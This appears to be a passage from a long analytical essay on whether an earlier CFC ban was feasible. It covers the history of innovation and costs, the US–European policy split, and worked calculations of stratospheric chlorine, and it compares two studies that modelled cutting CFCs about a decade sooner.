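This rise could reflect growth in chemistry research generally, so Dugoua compared the substitutes with a group of air pollutants, including benzene and formaldehyde, that companies use in similar industries but that have no connection with ozone. Relative to that group, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400% and articles by 500%. A second method, which builds an artificial comparison from the pollutants with the most similar history before 1987, gives increases of about 135% for patents and 180% for articles. The estimates differ widely, so the size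 of the effect is quite uncertain, but it is large by both methods.

Dugoua also found evidence against the popular belief that the industry had substitutes ready and supported the treaty in order to sell them. Companies with finished but unpatented inventions would have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty created a market. Instead, patents rose gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989.

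The timing has another possible explanation, though. In March 1988, between the treaty and the rise in patents, scientists reported that CFCs were causing the ozone hole. Dugoua checks whether consumer worry drove the research and finds that patents rose just as much for substitutes in products that consumers never see. But the report could also have led chemical companies to expect a total ban and start work on substitutes. The treaty and the ozone hole probably both contributed to the inventions, and patent counts can't separate their effects.

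Patents on these 14 chemicals stayed flat after the spray bans of the 1970s. Companies could comply by switching to butane and pumps, which taught them nothing about cooling refrigerators without CFCs. According to *From Stratospheric Ozone to Climate Change* (Mégie, 2006), the world spent $500 million a year on CFC substitutes between 1974 and 1978. That is hard to reconcile with so few patents unless most of the money went into sprays. A worldwide spray ban would therefore have kept a great deal of CFC out of the air, but it would not have ended the other uses much sooner. To do that, governments had to restrict those uses too. After the 1987 treaty did so, rich countries took a little over eight years to stop production. At the same pace, an agreement in 1980 would have ended their production around 1989.

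### Forecast costs and actual costs

Some forecasts of the cost of limiting CFCs were too high and others seem to have been too low, so the record is more mixed than the claims of either side. Opponents of a ban said that it would be ruinously expensive, and its supporters have said ever since that industry always exaggerates. *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (Hammitt 2000) compared forecasts of the marginal cost of limiting CFCs in the United States, meaning the cost of avoiding the last and most expensive kilogram, with the prices that people later paid. Forecasts from May 1986, before the treaty, greatly overestimated the cost for CFC-11 and CFC-12 and slightly underestimated it for CFC-113. Forecasts from August 1988 seem to have been too low.

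Regulators in other fields have a similar record. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) reviewed 25 environmental and workplace safety rules and found that the forecast cost was too high for 12 and too low for 6. Many of the forecasts were too high because the rule cut less pollution than planned, so the forecast benefits of those rules were probably too high as well.

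So the industry's estimate of two to five times the price might have been too high, as the 1986 forecasts for the same gases were, but a government in 1980 could not have assumed so. Cost estimates for the phase-out as a whole varied widely. EPA expected limits like those in the Montreal Protocol, a 50% cut, to cost the United States about $21 billion up to 2075 if industries adopted new methods quickly. *The High Cost Of Cool*, published by the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute shortly before the 1996 deadline, forecast that a complete phase-out would cost $44.5–99.4 billion over a single decade for refrigeration and air conditioning alone. EPA's analysis also dates from August 1988, so if its figures are the ones Hammitt found too low, the true cost was higher.

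By EPA's estimates, the costs would have had to be many times higher to exceed the benefits. EPA valued the benefits to Americans born before 2075 at nearly $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, which it valued at $3 million each. It reduced future costs and benefits by 2% a year. At 6%, which counts future lives for much less, the avoided cancer deaths were still worth about twelve times the cost.

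EPA also estimated the costs and benefits if the United States alone imposed the limits. The cost stayed at $21 billion, but the benefits fell to about $1.4 trillion. Even if EPA had overstated those benefits fiftyfold, they would still have exceeded the cost. That weakens the usual excuse that one country could do nothing without the others. But EPA assumed that CFC use would otherwise keep growing until 2050 and that half of the ozone layer would disappear by 2100. Like most of the estimates in the previous section, these compare a treaty with no treaty.

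A 1997 study for Environment Canada, the environment ministry, has the same limitation. It put the worldwide cost of the Montreal Protocol between 1987 and 2060 at $235 billion and the benefits at $459 billion. The benefits covered only reduced ultraviolet damage to fisheries, crops and materials such as plastics. The study also estimated the skin cancers and cataracts avoided, with almost the same numbers that CHE quoted, but put no money value on them.

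Mégie's estimate of the worldwide cost, $256 billion between 1975 and 2075, is in the same range as Environment Canada's, though he warns that shifting the discount rate by two points would change it by about 80%. In his model, earlier action costs about 13% more. Nothing in these estimates suggests that a ban in the late 1970s would have been unaffordable.

### The pause in Washington

American law allowed a broader ban. In 1977 Congress ordered the head of EPA to propose controls on anything that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere in a way that endangered health. That is a low standard of proof, about the same as the European Commission's "reasonable grounds for concern". In 1980 EPA announced that it was considering a freeze on the uses that the spray ban did not cover.

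In the same year, CFC makers and users, led by DuPont, formed a lobby group called the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. Reagan took office in January 1981 with a promise to cut regulation, and EPA did not adopt the freeze. The agency did not formally replace the proposal until 1986, when it issued a plan to do more research and make new decisions alongside international talks. By then the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had petitioned for the spray ban in 1974, had sued EPA for failing to act.

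The change of government in Washington and the resistance of industry explain this pause better than the falling forecasts do, though the forecasts certainly helped to prolong it. When the freeze stalled in 1981, the Academy's most recent estimate was 16.5%, the highest it ever published. Chemists were already revising the figure down, but the Academy did not report the lower one until 1982. On paper, 1980 was the best moment of the thirteen years for regulating refrigerants and foams, because governments had the most alarming forecast, a legal duty to act in the largest market and DuPont's newly published list of promising substitutes.

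### The split between America and Europe

Even an American freeze would have covered less than half of the world's CFC use, and Europe was reluctant to act. West Germany asked for a ban on CFC sprays throughout the European Community in the late 1970s, but the Community agreed only to cap production capacity and cut CFC use in sprays by 30%.

When treaty talks began in 1982, each side came to favour the measure it had already adopted. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, which would have cost them nothing more. The Community wanted a worldwide cap on capacity, which would have cost its own producers nothing for years. The two sides could not agree, so the 1985 convention contained no cuts.

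Each side had a reasonable objection to the other's proposal. A spray ban cuts CFC use once, and growth in other uses can cancel that cut, which is roughly what happened after the American ban. EPA found that Americans in the mid-1980s still used 0.91 kilograms of CFC-11 and CFC-12 per person, against 0.81 in the Community and 0.48 in Japan. Europeans could fairly ask why they should give up CFC sprays when Americans used more CFCs per person even without them. The Americans could reply that a cap well above current output allowed emissions to rise. Combining a spray ban with a cap would have been much better than either alone, but nobody proposed it in time.

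In September 1986 the Alliance and DuPont both accepted that there should be international limits on the growth of CFCs. DuPont did not want the United States to act alone. In 1987 it told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", according to the campaigners' *Du Pont*. Its position makes commercial sense, because American companies had already lost their spray business to one national ban while European competitors kept theirs, and a treaty would bind everyone.

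The treaty may even have been good for producers. When a government limits the supply of a product that people still need, the price rises, and whoever holds the quotas collects the difference. EPA estimated that giving CFC makers the quotas for free would transfer between $1.9 billion and $7.3 billion to them from American customers by 2000. It worried that the money would give them a reason to introduce substitutes slowly. A limit on CFCs was therefore a smaller threat to DuPont than its lobbying in the early 1980s had implied, though this doesn't show that the company changed its mind for the money.

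Luck played a part as well. Britain, the European Community's strongest opponent of controls, held the Community's presidency until the end of 1986. After that, Belgium, Denmark and Germany, which all favoured controls, led the Community's side of the talks. In Washington, several officials wanted to weaken the American position, and Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, overruled them. If the outcome depended on these chance events, nobody can say that an agreement was bound to come in 1987 or that one was impossible in 1980.

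### Did it take an ozone hole?

Many people who lived through these events believe that only the ozone hole made a strong treaty possible. Rowland told Ochert (1999), in *A warm weather warning*, that in late 1973 he would have thought an international agreement within 13 years unlikely. He and Molina had been talking about future losses, then suddenly half of the ozone over Antarctica was missing. "It's the timescale that drove people to action," he said. The sequence of events supports him, since the talks had produced no cuts before the discovery and produced a treaty 28 months after it.

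The negotiators did not know what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and said so. In its 1987 scientific review, EPA found too little evidence to tell whether the cause was chlorine and bromine or something else, such as a change in air movements or in the sun. It added that even if industrial chemicals were the cause, Antarctic conditions were so unusual that similar losses might not occur anywhere else. EPA therefore left the hole out of its calculations, and was still doing so in August 1988, five months after a panel of scientists convened by NASA tied the hole to CFCs. EPA based its official case for a 50% cut on the same kind of model used in the 1970s, in which chlorine reacted only with other gases, and on the expectation that CFC use would keep growing.

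This is a good argument about evidence. If officials could justify the 1987 treaty without the hole, they could have made much the same case in 1980, when the forecast of ozone loss was higher. But the people using EPA's model knew about the hole, even though the model did not include it. EPA acknowledged in its analysis that the discovery had increased concern and that the models might be underestimating the effects of CFCs. The hole's main effect before 1988 was probably to raise this concern and doubt. Opponents of regulation had relied on forecasts that ozone would fall by a few per cent in a century, and it was difficult to keep relying on those forecasts after the models had missed the loss of nearly half the ozone over Antarctica.

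Governments also took stronger measures as the evidence grew. When ozone depletion was only a theory, a few countries banned CFC sprays. After the ozone hole was discovered, but before anyone could explain it, governments agreed to halve consumption. They decided to end production altogether after scientists had settled the cause. DuPont told Congress in 1987 that there was no crisis, but nine days after NASA's panel reported in March 1988, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. The parties agreed on a full phase-out in 1990. Other things were changing in those years, so the pattern proves little by itself, but it suggests that the total ban required a visible disaster and that a weaker measure could have come without one.

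The most plausible earlier ban is therefore a worldwide end to CFC sprays between about 1978 and 1980, with a freeze on other uses soon afterwards. It would have cost little and needed no new inventions, mainly just different decisions in Brussels and Washington. Chemists could have made a full phase-out possible by the end of the 1980s, but governments would have had to shut down an industry based on a forecast that kept changing.

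Willi and colleagues chose a ban that is more ambitious than this in its timing and reach, but more cautious about some uses. In their scenario the whole world, including developing countries, acts from 1975, only a year after the warning and three years before the American spray ban took effect. If a real ban had taken four years longer, emissions from sprays alone would have been up to 2 million tonnes higher. The scenario also lets many refrigerators and insulating foams go on using CFCs until the dates in the actual treaty. If an early freeze had kept DuPont's chemists at work in 1981, those uses might have ended several years sooner.

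## Calculating what an earlier ban does to stratospheric chlorine

Each year that governments delayed a CFC ban added roughly 1% to the later peak in the stratosphere's ozone-destroying power. Calculating that figure means estimating how much CFC companies sold for each use, when it escaped, how much stayed in the air, and how much of its chlorine it released in the stratosphere. Willi and colleagues did this by computer for each year from 1950, but a pocket calculator is enough for a decent estimate.

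### From sales to emissions

The sales figures come from AFEAS, an industry research programme, and the UN's climate secretariat, UNFCCC, publishes them. *CFC-11 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002) shows that sales for sprays fell from 195,000 tonnes in 1976 to 110,000 in 1987, while sales for insulating foam rose from 52,000 to 160,000. *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002) shows a similar shift for the other main gas over the same period, with sprays falling from 237,000 tonnes to 114,000 and refrigeration and air conditioning rising from 128,000 to 219,000.

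AFEAS did not measure emissions. It calculated them from sales, with a rule for each use. The rules are in UNFCCC's *Production and Atmospheric Release*, which covers CFC-11, and in a UNFCCC table of the same name for CFC-12:

- Sprays release half their gas in the year of manufacture and the rest the year after.
- Soft foam releases 83% in the year of manufacture.
- Refrigeration equipment that isn't permanently sealed loses its gas about 4.5 years after manufacture, on average.
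- Sealed refrigerators keep theirs for about ten years.
- Insulating foam loses 3.66% of its accumulated CFC-11 each year. (AFEAS used this rule from 1994 onwards, and a faster one before that.)

CFCs that have been produced but not yet emitted are called the bank. CFC-11 emissions barely changed between 1977 and 1987, rising from 304,000 tonnes to 311,000, but the bank of CFC-11 grew from 529,000 tonnes to 989,000. More than four-fifths of it was in insulating foam.

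### The one-box equation

The simplest model of a gas in the air treats the whole atmosphere as one well-stirred box. Emissions add to the concentration, and natural breakdown takes away a fixed share of it every year:

d*C*/d*t* = *E*/*m* − *C*/*τ*

*C* is the concentration in parts per trillion, *E* is the year's emissions in tonnes, *τ* is the atmospheric lifetime in years, and *m* is the mass of gas equal to one part per trillion. The atmosphere contains about 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> moles of air, so one part per trillion is about 180 million moles. A mole of CFC-11 weighs 137 grams, so its *m* is about 24,000 tonnes. For CFC-12, which is lighter, *m* is about 21,000 tonnes.

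If emissions stayed constant, the concentration would rise until breakdown matched emissions and then stay at *Eτ*/*m*. A longer lifetime therefore means a higher final level and a slower approach to it.

We can check the equation against Rowland's air samples, which contained 170 parts per trillion of CFC-11 in 1979. Starting from that concentration and using the reported emissions and a lifetime of 52 years, the equation gives 227 parts per trillion in 1987, while Rowland measured 250.

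The UNFCCC tables cover only companies that reported to AFEAS, so most of the missing 23 parts per trillion probably came from other companies' factories. True emissions of CFC-11 would have to be about a quarter higher than reported to match the air samples. Willi and colleagues had the same problem and let their model scale up reported production until its results fitted the measurements.

### From concentration to EESC

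A concentration at ground level is not yet a threat to ozone. Newman, Daniel and colleagues (2007), in *A new formulation of equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC)*, set out the conversion that most later work builds on. Newman also led the best-known no-treaty study. In a slightly simplified form, the formula is

EESC(*t*) = Σ *n* × *f* × *C*(*t* − *L*) for chlorine + 60 × Σ *n* × *f* × *C*(*t* − *L*) for bromine

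For each gas, *n* is the number of chlorine or bromine atoms in a molecule and *f* is the fractional release, the share of the gas that has broken apart by the time the air reaches the place in question. *L* is the time the air takes to get there, about 3 years for the middle latitudes and 5.5 for the poles. The factor of 60 is the extra weight given to bromine.

Using a single delay, *L*, is a simplification. Stratospheric air is a mixture of younger and older air, and Newman and colleagues average over the whole mixture, which lowers the peaks slightly. The chlorine in ground-level CFC-11 peaked at 809 parts per trillion in 1994, but the amount reaching the polar stratosphere peaked at about 788, in 2001, because some of the air there was always from earlier, cleaner years.

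With Newman and colleagues' release fractions, the formula gives the following contributions for the air of 2000, in parts per trillion.

| Gas | Atoms that count | Amount in the air, 2000 | Released, middle latitudes | EESC, middle latitudes | Released, poles | EESC, poles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 3 chlorine | 263 | 47% | 370 | 99% | 780 |
| CFC-12 | 2 chlorine | 538 | 23% | 247 | 86% | 925 |
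| Carbon tetrachloride | 4 chlorine | 99 | 56% | 221 | 100% | 395 |
| Methyl chloroform | 3 chlorine | 50 | 67% | 100 | 99% | 148 |
| Methyl bromide | 1 bromine | 8.9 | 60% | 320 | 99% | 529 |
| Methyl chloride | 1 chlorine | 550 | 44% | 242 | 91% | 500 |
| Ten other gases | | | | 329 | | 748 |
| Total | | | | about 1,830 | | about 4,030 |

There was twice as much CFC-12 as CFC-11 in the air, but CFC-12 contributes less equivalent chlorine over the middle latitudes, because more than three-quarters of it is still intact there. Over the poles it contributes more than CFC-11. Methyl bromide, at under 9 parts per trillion, accounts for a sixth of the middle-latitude total.

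The table also shows the limits of what any CFC ban could have achieved. CFC-11 and CFC-12 together account for about a third of EESC at middle latitudes and 42% at the poles. Methyl chloride comes mostly from natural sources, so no treaty could have removed it.

### What one year of delay added

The worked example below is the author's own illustration, not a published estimate. It calculates how much of the chlorine in the air came from the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that companies reported releasing from 1978 to 1987, the ten years before the treaty's first limits. It leaves releases before and after that period unchanged.

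Reported emissions over the decade averaged 270,000 tonnes a year of CFC-11 and 352,000 of CFC-12. Dividing by *m* gives 11.2 parts per trillion of CFC-11 and 16.8 of CFC-12 for each year. A CFC-11 molecule carries three chlorine atoms and a CFC-12 molecule two, so each gas supplied about 34 parts per trillion of chlorine a year. Together, they added about 67 parts per trillion for each year of delay.

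On average, the gas from these ten years went into the air at the start of 1983, 17 years before 2000 and 67 years before 2050. CFC-11 has a lifetime of 52 years, so 72% of it is left in 2000 and 28% in 2050. CFC-12 has a lifetime of 102 years, so 85% is left in 2000 and 52% in 2050.

| Parts per trillion | CFC-11 | CFC-12 | Chlorine from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added by one average year | 11.2 | 16.8 | 67 |
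| Added by all ten years | 112 | 168 | 673 |
| Of the ten years' gas, left in 2000 | 81 | 142 | 527 |
| Of the ten years' gas, left in 2050 | 31 | 87 | 267 |

One year's delay still accounts for about 53 parts per trillion of chlorine in 2000 and 27 in 2050. CFC-11 and CFC-12 contribute equal amounts of chlorine at first, but by 2050 about two-thirds of what remains is in CFC-12.

Some years of delay added more chlorine than others. The emissions of 1974 added 80 parts per trillion, those of 1982 only 62, and those of 1987 about 76. Spray bans and boycotts had lowered the amount somewhat by 1982, but growth in other uses was reversing that by 1987.

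Newman and colleagues put the actual peaks of EESC at 1,931 parts per trillion in the middle latitudes in mid-1996 and 4,045 at the poles in early 2001. After allowing for transport to the stratosphere, decay on the way and the release fractions, the ten years' emissions contributed about 200 parts per trillion (10%) to the middle-latitude peak and 515 (13%) to the polar one, or a little over 1% for each year of emissions.

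These shares are probably too low. If true emissions of both gases were a quarter higher than reported, as the air samples suggest for CFC-11, one year added about 84 parts per trillion of chlorine instead of 67, and the ten years come to 13% and 16% of the peaks. The example also leaves out CFC-113 and the gas sold in those years that was still in the bank at the end of 1987.

### Why the peak falls but hardly moves

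Willi and colleagues found that the early ban they modeled lowered the peak in EESC without changing its date much, which they attribute to the lifetimes of the gases and the time they spend in equipment. The one-box equation suggests a more specific reason. A concentration peaks when emissions fall below natural breakdown, so the date of the peak depends on when that happens, while its height depends on all the emissions and breakdown up to then.

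When CFC-11 peaked at about 270 parts per trillion, natural breakdown was removing 5.2 parts per trillion a year, or about 125,000 tonnes. Reported emissions fell below that amount between 1993 and 1994, from 158,000 tonnes to 79,000, and the concentration at ground level peaked in 1994. This match in timing is partly luck, because most of the sudden drop came from AFEAS switching in 1994 to its slower rule for how foam releases CFC-11.

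Suppose the world had cut CFC-11 emissions by two-thirds in 1979, about as much as the technology of the time allowed. Judging by air samples, emissions were adding about 14 parts per trillion (ppt) a year before the cut. Afterwards they would have added 4.7 ppt a year, while breakdown would have removed 3.3 ppt a year at a concentration of 170 ppt. The concentration would have kept rising very slowly, to about 188 ppt by 1994. The treaty would then have ended the remaining uses, as it did, and the concentration would have peaked at about the same time as it actually did, but some 30% lower.

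If a complete ban had stopped all CFC-11 production at the end of 1978, the sprays already in shops and bathrooms would have emptied within about a year, and the slow leak from foam and refrigerators would have been smaller than natural breakdown. Atmospheric CFC-11 would have peaked in about 1980. The rule that an early ban lowers the peak but doesn't move it therefore applies only to partial bans, such as the one Willi and colleagues modelled.

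A complete CFC ban would have moved the peak in EESC less than the peak in CFC-11, because more than half of EESC comes from other gases. Methyl chloroform, carbon tetrachloride and the halons were still on sale in the 1980s, and a ban on CFCs alone would not have stopped those sales. Bromine in the middle-latitude stratosphere peaked in 2001, about six years after chlorine. Willi and colleagues kept all these other gases on their actual paths, which helps limit how far the date of the EESC peak moves.

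The recovery date is much easier to move than the peak, because EESC rises steeply and falls slowly. Polar EESC has to fall by about 2,000 parts per trillion to return to its 1980 level, and WMO reports that by 2025, a quarter of a century after the peak, it had fallen only about a third of the way. That is an average of about 27 parts per trillion a year. Newman and colleagues expected the poles to recover in 2067, when about 200 parts per trillion would still come from the emissions of 1978–87. Without those emissions, the poles would recover seven or eight years sooner at the average pace, and even sooner in practice, because the decline slows over time.

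The 1980 benchmark would not have changed, because the air over the poles in 1980 had mostly left the ground in about 1974 or 1975, before any ban in this example began.

### Why halving wasn't enough

The 50% cut agreed in 1987 would have left both gases increasing until they reached the levels given by the same equation. Reporting companies made 350,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in 1986. Half of that, 175,000 tonnes a year, would all eventually escape, adding 7.3 parts per trillion a year. With 250 parts per trillion in the air in 1987, breakdown removed only 4.8 parts per trillion a year. CFC-11 would have kept rising until it levelled off at 7.3 × 52, or about 380 parts per trillion.

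CFC-12 would have done worse, because only about 1% of it breaks down each year. Producing 199,000 tonnes a year, half the 1986 amount, would have added 9.5 parts per trillion to the air annually. At the 538 parts per trillion that the air actually contained in 2000, breakdown would have removed only 5.3 parts per trillion a year. With production held at half the 1986 amount, the concentration would eventually have levelled off at about 970 parts per trillion.

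| Parts per trillion | Actual level, 2000 | Final level after a 50% cut |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 263 | about 380 |
| CFC-12 | 538 | about 970 |
| Chlorine from both | about 1,860 | about 3,070 |

Under a permanent 50% cut, CFC-11 and CFC-12 would eventually have held about 65% more chlorine than they did in 2000. CFC-11 takes 36 years to get halfway to its final level, and CFC-12 takes 71. The true chlorine level would have been higher, because this calculation leaves out the companies that didn't report and the extra consumption that the treaty allowed developing countries.

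The 50% cut still helped. Final concentrations are proportional to emissions, so holding production at the 1986 rate would have taken both gases to twice these levels, and 3% growth would have taken them much higher. But with emissions halved, concentrations would still have risen towards their new, lower final levels.

### What changes with leakier foam or longer lifetimes

The least certain part of the calculation is how fast gas leaves the bank, and insulating foam is the biggest unknown. A third of the CFC-11 that companies sold from 1978 to 1987 went into this foam. The table shows what share of a tonne of CFC-11 made at the start of 1983 is in the air at two later dates, calculated using the one-box equation with different leak rates.

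| Where the tonne goes | In the air, 2000 | In the air, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| A spray can, released at once | 72% | 28% |
| Foam that loses 7.3% of its gas a year | 60% | 36% |
| Foam that loses 3.66% a year (the AFEAS rate) | 39% | 40% |
| Foam that loses 1.8% a year | 23% | 35% |

The rate at which foam leaks its gas has a large effect in 2000 but surprisingly little in 2050. Foam that leaks slowly keeps its gas out of the air during the worst years of ozone loss, then continues releasing it after most of the spray-can gas has gone. A fourfold difference in leak rate changes the 2050 share by only about five percentage points, because gas that leaks earlier has had longer to break down.

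In the worked example, counting everything that companies made in the ten years, and not only what escaped by 1987, barely changes the chlorine left in 2000. It raises the amount left in 2050 from about 267 parts per trillion to a little over 300. (That gas does not have to escape, since someone could collect the foam and destroy it first.)

Willi and colleagues tested two treatments of the bank. In their own model, which tracks each year's production separately, CFC-11 emissions end by 2070. The usual method in the international assessments releases a fixed share of the bank every year, so emissions continue past 2100. Willi and colleagues say the choice makes essentially no difference to their conclusions. That is to be expected, because the same error appears in both the real history and the earlier-ban scenario, and mostly cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

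The lifetimes, by contrast, matter little at first and more as time passes. If both were 15% shorter, the ten years' emissions would leave 505 parts per trillion of chlorine in 2000 instead of 527, and 229 in 2050 instead of 267. If both were 15% longer, the figures would be 544 and 300. A 15% error in the lifetimes therefore changes the result by 3 to 4% in 2000 and by 12 to 14% in 2050.

Uncertainty in the release fractions matters more in the middle latitudes, where CFC-12's is only 23%. Newman and colleagues calculate that raising it by ten percentage points would add 102 parts per trillion to the peak and delay recovery by 2.6 years. Their fractions come from samples that research aircraft collected in the lower stratosphere. They differ from the older set, which came from a model, and in 2007 nobody had worked out why.

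Recovery dates are more sensitive to assumptions than peaks are because chlorine declines so slowly. Adding one year to the average age of the air delays recovery by about ten years but moves the peak by only 1 to 1.5 years. Newman and colleagues expected the middle latitudes to recover in 2041, with a 95% range of 2028 to 2049. The older release fractions gave 2049, the last year of that range. Estimates of how much an earlier ban would have lowered the peak are therefore much more reliable than estimates of how many years sooner it would have brought recovery.

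## Two studies of a ban about ten years earlier

Two studies have modelled a world that cut CFCs about ten years sooner, and their results differ on whether the ozone hole would still have opened. In *A Pro-Active Stratospheric Ozone Protection Scenario* (2003), Ha-Duong, Mégie and Hauglustaine found that two rounds of cuts, in 1978 and 1988, would have prevented the hole. Willi and colleagues found in 2021 that a smaller hole would have opened even if the world had replaced most CFCs from 1975. The 2003 result depends on a chlorine threshold that doesn't suit the model, and with a suitable threshold the hole opens in that study too.

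Hardly any other studies seem to have modelled an earlier ban. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* lists the main modelling studies up to 2015, including one by Egorova and colleagues that covers 1987 to 2100, and all of them compare the treaty with a world without it. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* comes closest. Its "opportunity lost" scenario assumes that all the CFCs still held in equipment and foam were destroyed in 2000, 25 years after the warning, but it leaves the history of production unchanged.

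### Halving production twice

Mégie explained the 2003 scenario more fully in 2006. It starts from his estimate that the stratosphere can break down about 200,000 tonnes of CFCs a year and still hold less than 2 parts per billion of chlorine, the level he links to the ozone hole. In 1978 the world was making about 800,000 tonnes of CFCs and halons, four times as much.

In the scenario, governments agree in 1978 to halve CFC production at once. Chlorine keeps rising, but slowly enough to give them time to respond. In the mid-1980s, as in reality, scientists find the first reliable evidence of ozone loss, a fall of about 5% at altitudes between 35 and 45 kilometres. This persuades governments to halve production again by 1988, to a quarter of its original level. Chlorine stops rising in the early 1990s at about 1.9 parts per billion.

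The 200,000-tonne limit holds up fairly well. If the world released 100,000 tonnes each of CFC-11 and CFC-12 every year forever, the two gases would level off at about 1.6 parts per billion of chlorine, according to the one-box equation. Natural methyl chloride adds 0.55, so the total is about 2.2, a little over the chlorine limit.

Mégie also writes that holding production at 400,000 tonnes a year would eventually take chlorine to about 9 parts per billion. That doesn't fit with the limit, because doubling emissions can only double the industrial part, which gives about 3.8 parts per billion. A million tonnes a year would produce close to 9, so that figure probably assumes no cuts.

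In this scenario, factories keep making 200,000 tonnes a year indefinitely for uses that are hard to replace, so it is not a complete ban. In the real world, Mégie expects chlorine to drop below 2 parts per billion around 2050 and keep falling. In the scenario, it stays near 1.9 for as long as production continues. The scenario would therefore have been better than reality for people in 1995 but worse for people in 2080.

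Mégie also offers a rule of thumb that ten years of indecision produced 50 years of imbalance in the atmosphere, but the later study suggests that each year of waiting delays recovery by closer to two years than five. Mégie reasons that a million tonnes a year is five times what the stratosphere can dispose of, so each extra year of production takes five years to clear. This would be right if the extra gas began to break down only after everything else had gone. But all the gas in the air breaks down at the same time, and only 28% of the CFC-11 released in 1983 will be left in 2050.

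### What the two halvings would have cost

Ha-Duong's team also estimated the cost of acting earlier by linking a model of the stratosphere to an economic model. For each of fourteen industrial sectors, they multiplied the amount of each chemical that companies had to replace by the extra cost of the substitute. Earlier action would have cost about $2 billion a year more than the real treaty for the first two decades and about the same for the next fifteen years. After 2010 it would have saved about $1 billion a year, because the essential uses could continue.

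The treaty as it happened cost $256 billion between 1975 and 2075, in 1997 dollars and with future costs reduced by 5% a year. The 2003 study's table gives $319 billion for the earlier cuts, which is 25% more. The study's text gives the increase as 13%, and Mégie repeated that figure in 2006.

Judging by the yearly figures, the table appears to be right. Valued in 1997 at a rate of 5%, an extra $2 billion a year from 1975 to 1994 comes to about $77 billion, and savings of $1 billion a year from 2011 to 2075 are worth about $10 billion. The difference of $66 billion is close to the table's gap of $63 billion and twice the $33 billion that 13% would give. This check assumes that the team valued its totals in 1997, the year of its prices, but the published figures don't make that clear.

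Even a 25% difference is modest compared with industry's forecasts in the 1980s. A discount rate below 5% makes it smaller, because the extra spending comes early and the savings come late. With a 2% rate, Mégie estimates a difference of about 3%. None of these figures includes the value of a thicker ozone layer.

The model also leaves out some of what the delay cost. It assigns no cost to what actually happened between 1979 and 1986, because it counts only spending it attributes to the treaty. During those years, companies built factories and production lines around CFCs, such as the electronics plants that came to depend on CFC-113, and later had to convert them. If the model had counted that waste, the cost gap between an earlier ban and what actually happened would be smaller.

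### Replacing CFCs with what was available

Willi and colleagues asked which uses of CFCs companies could have given up with the technology of the mid-1970s, rather than starting from a safe limit, and then worked out how the atmosphere would have responded. Their paper appeared in a journal issue in memory of Mario Molina, who had discussed the question at some length with one of them, Ravishankara. Another co-author, Mack McFarland, had retired from DuPont.

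The scenario changes each use separately.

| Gas and use | Change |
|---|---|
| CFC-11 and CFC-12 in sprays | 97% less from 1975 |
| CFC-11 in soft foam | Almost none from 1975 |
| CFC-11 and CFC-12 in insulating foam | Half as much from 1975 |
| CFC-12 in refrigeration | HCFC-22 replaces a fifth from 1980 |
| Whatever CFC-11 and CFC-12 remains | A further quarter less, through better servicing |
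| CFC-113 | None from 1975 |
| CFC-114 and CFC-115 | No growth after 1975 |

The remaining CFC uses, and all the other ozone-depleting substances, follow their actual history.

These changes amount to a deeper cut than the two-thirds that a spray ban and better servicing would have achieved alone. In 1976, sales of CFC-11 for sprays and insulating foam, and of CFC-12 for sprays and refrigeration, totalled 612,000 tonnes. The scenario's changes would have left about 106,000 tonnes, a cut of 83%. In 1987, sales for the same four uses were almost the same, at 603,000 tonnes, but the scenario would have cut them by only 67%, because refrigeration and foam, the uses it changed least, had grown.

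The split between uses in the 1970s is less certain than it looks from these figures. Willi and colleagues considered the pre-1980 sales records too patchy to rely on, so they estimated how much went to each use in the years when their scenario makes the biggest difference.

### A lower peak and an earlier recovery

The earlier substitutions lower peak EESC by about 20% over the middle latitudes, to roughly its 1987 level, and by about 30% over the poles, to roughly its 1985 level. Global ozone loss stays well below the 5% that the world actually reached. EESC returns to its 1980 level about 20 years sooner in the middle latitudes and 25 years sooner at the poles.

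A 30% cut in peak chlorine makes a large difference in time because chlorine is leaving the polar stratosphere so slowly. The actual polar peak was 4,045 parts per trillion, and 30% less would be about 2,830. By 2025 the actual level had fallen about a third of the way back to 2,000, to roughly 3,400, so there is more chlorine over Antarctica today than there would have been in the scenario's worst year. Willi and colleagues count three decades in which actual chlorine exceeded the scenario's peak, and at the average pace of decline since 2001 it will continue to do so until the mid-2040s.

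The scenario also limits warming. The combined radiative forcing of all ozone-depleting substances peaks about 0.12 watts per square metre lower, which is about half the reduction of 0.25 that stopping all emissions at the end of 1975 would have achieved by 2010. Between 1975 and 2000 the scenario avoids 85 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, equal to about 16% of the 547 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that people emitted in those years.

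The 85 billion tonnes is plausible. At the warming values that Willi and colleagues use, the reported emissions of CFC-11 and CFC-12 from 1978 to 1987 were equivalent to about 5 billion tonnes a year. Their scenario avoids an average of 3.3 billion tonnes a year, or two-thirds of that. This is about right, since the scenario cuts sales by 67 to 83% but old refrigerators and foam continue to leak.

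The forcing falls by a larger share than EESC does because CFCs cause most of the warming from these gases, while much of the ozone damage comes from bromine compounds and carbon tetrachloride, which are unchanged in the scenario.

Under the assumptions Willi and colleagues made, the climate gain came mainly from changes to hairspray and deodorant, which would have removed 230,000 tonnes of CFCs. They attribute most of the gain to "the substitution of CFC-12 with HCFC-22", but a fifth of the CFC-12 sold for refrigeration in 1976 was only about 26,000 tonnes. They also left out the cooling effect of ozone loss, which an earlier ban would have reduced, so the net gain is somewhat smaller than 0.12.

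### Twelve years or twenty-five

In 2025, Andersen and colleagues reprinted one of the EESC graphs but read a different result from it. They wrote that EESC would have returned to 2,000 parts per trillion, which they call the 1978 level, about 12 years earlier than scientists now expect. Willi and colleagues, who use 2,000 as the level at which the ozone hole disappears, put the difference at 25 years for the poles. Stephen Andersen and Guus Velders are authors of both papers, and the later one contains no explanation for the change.

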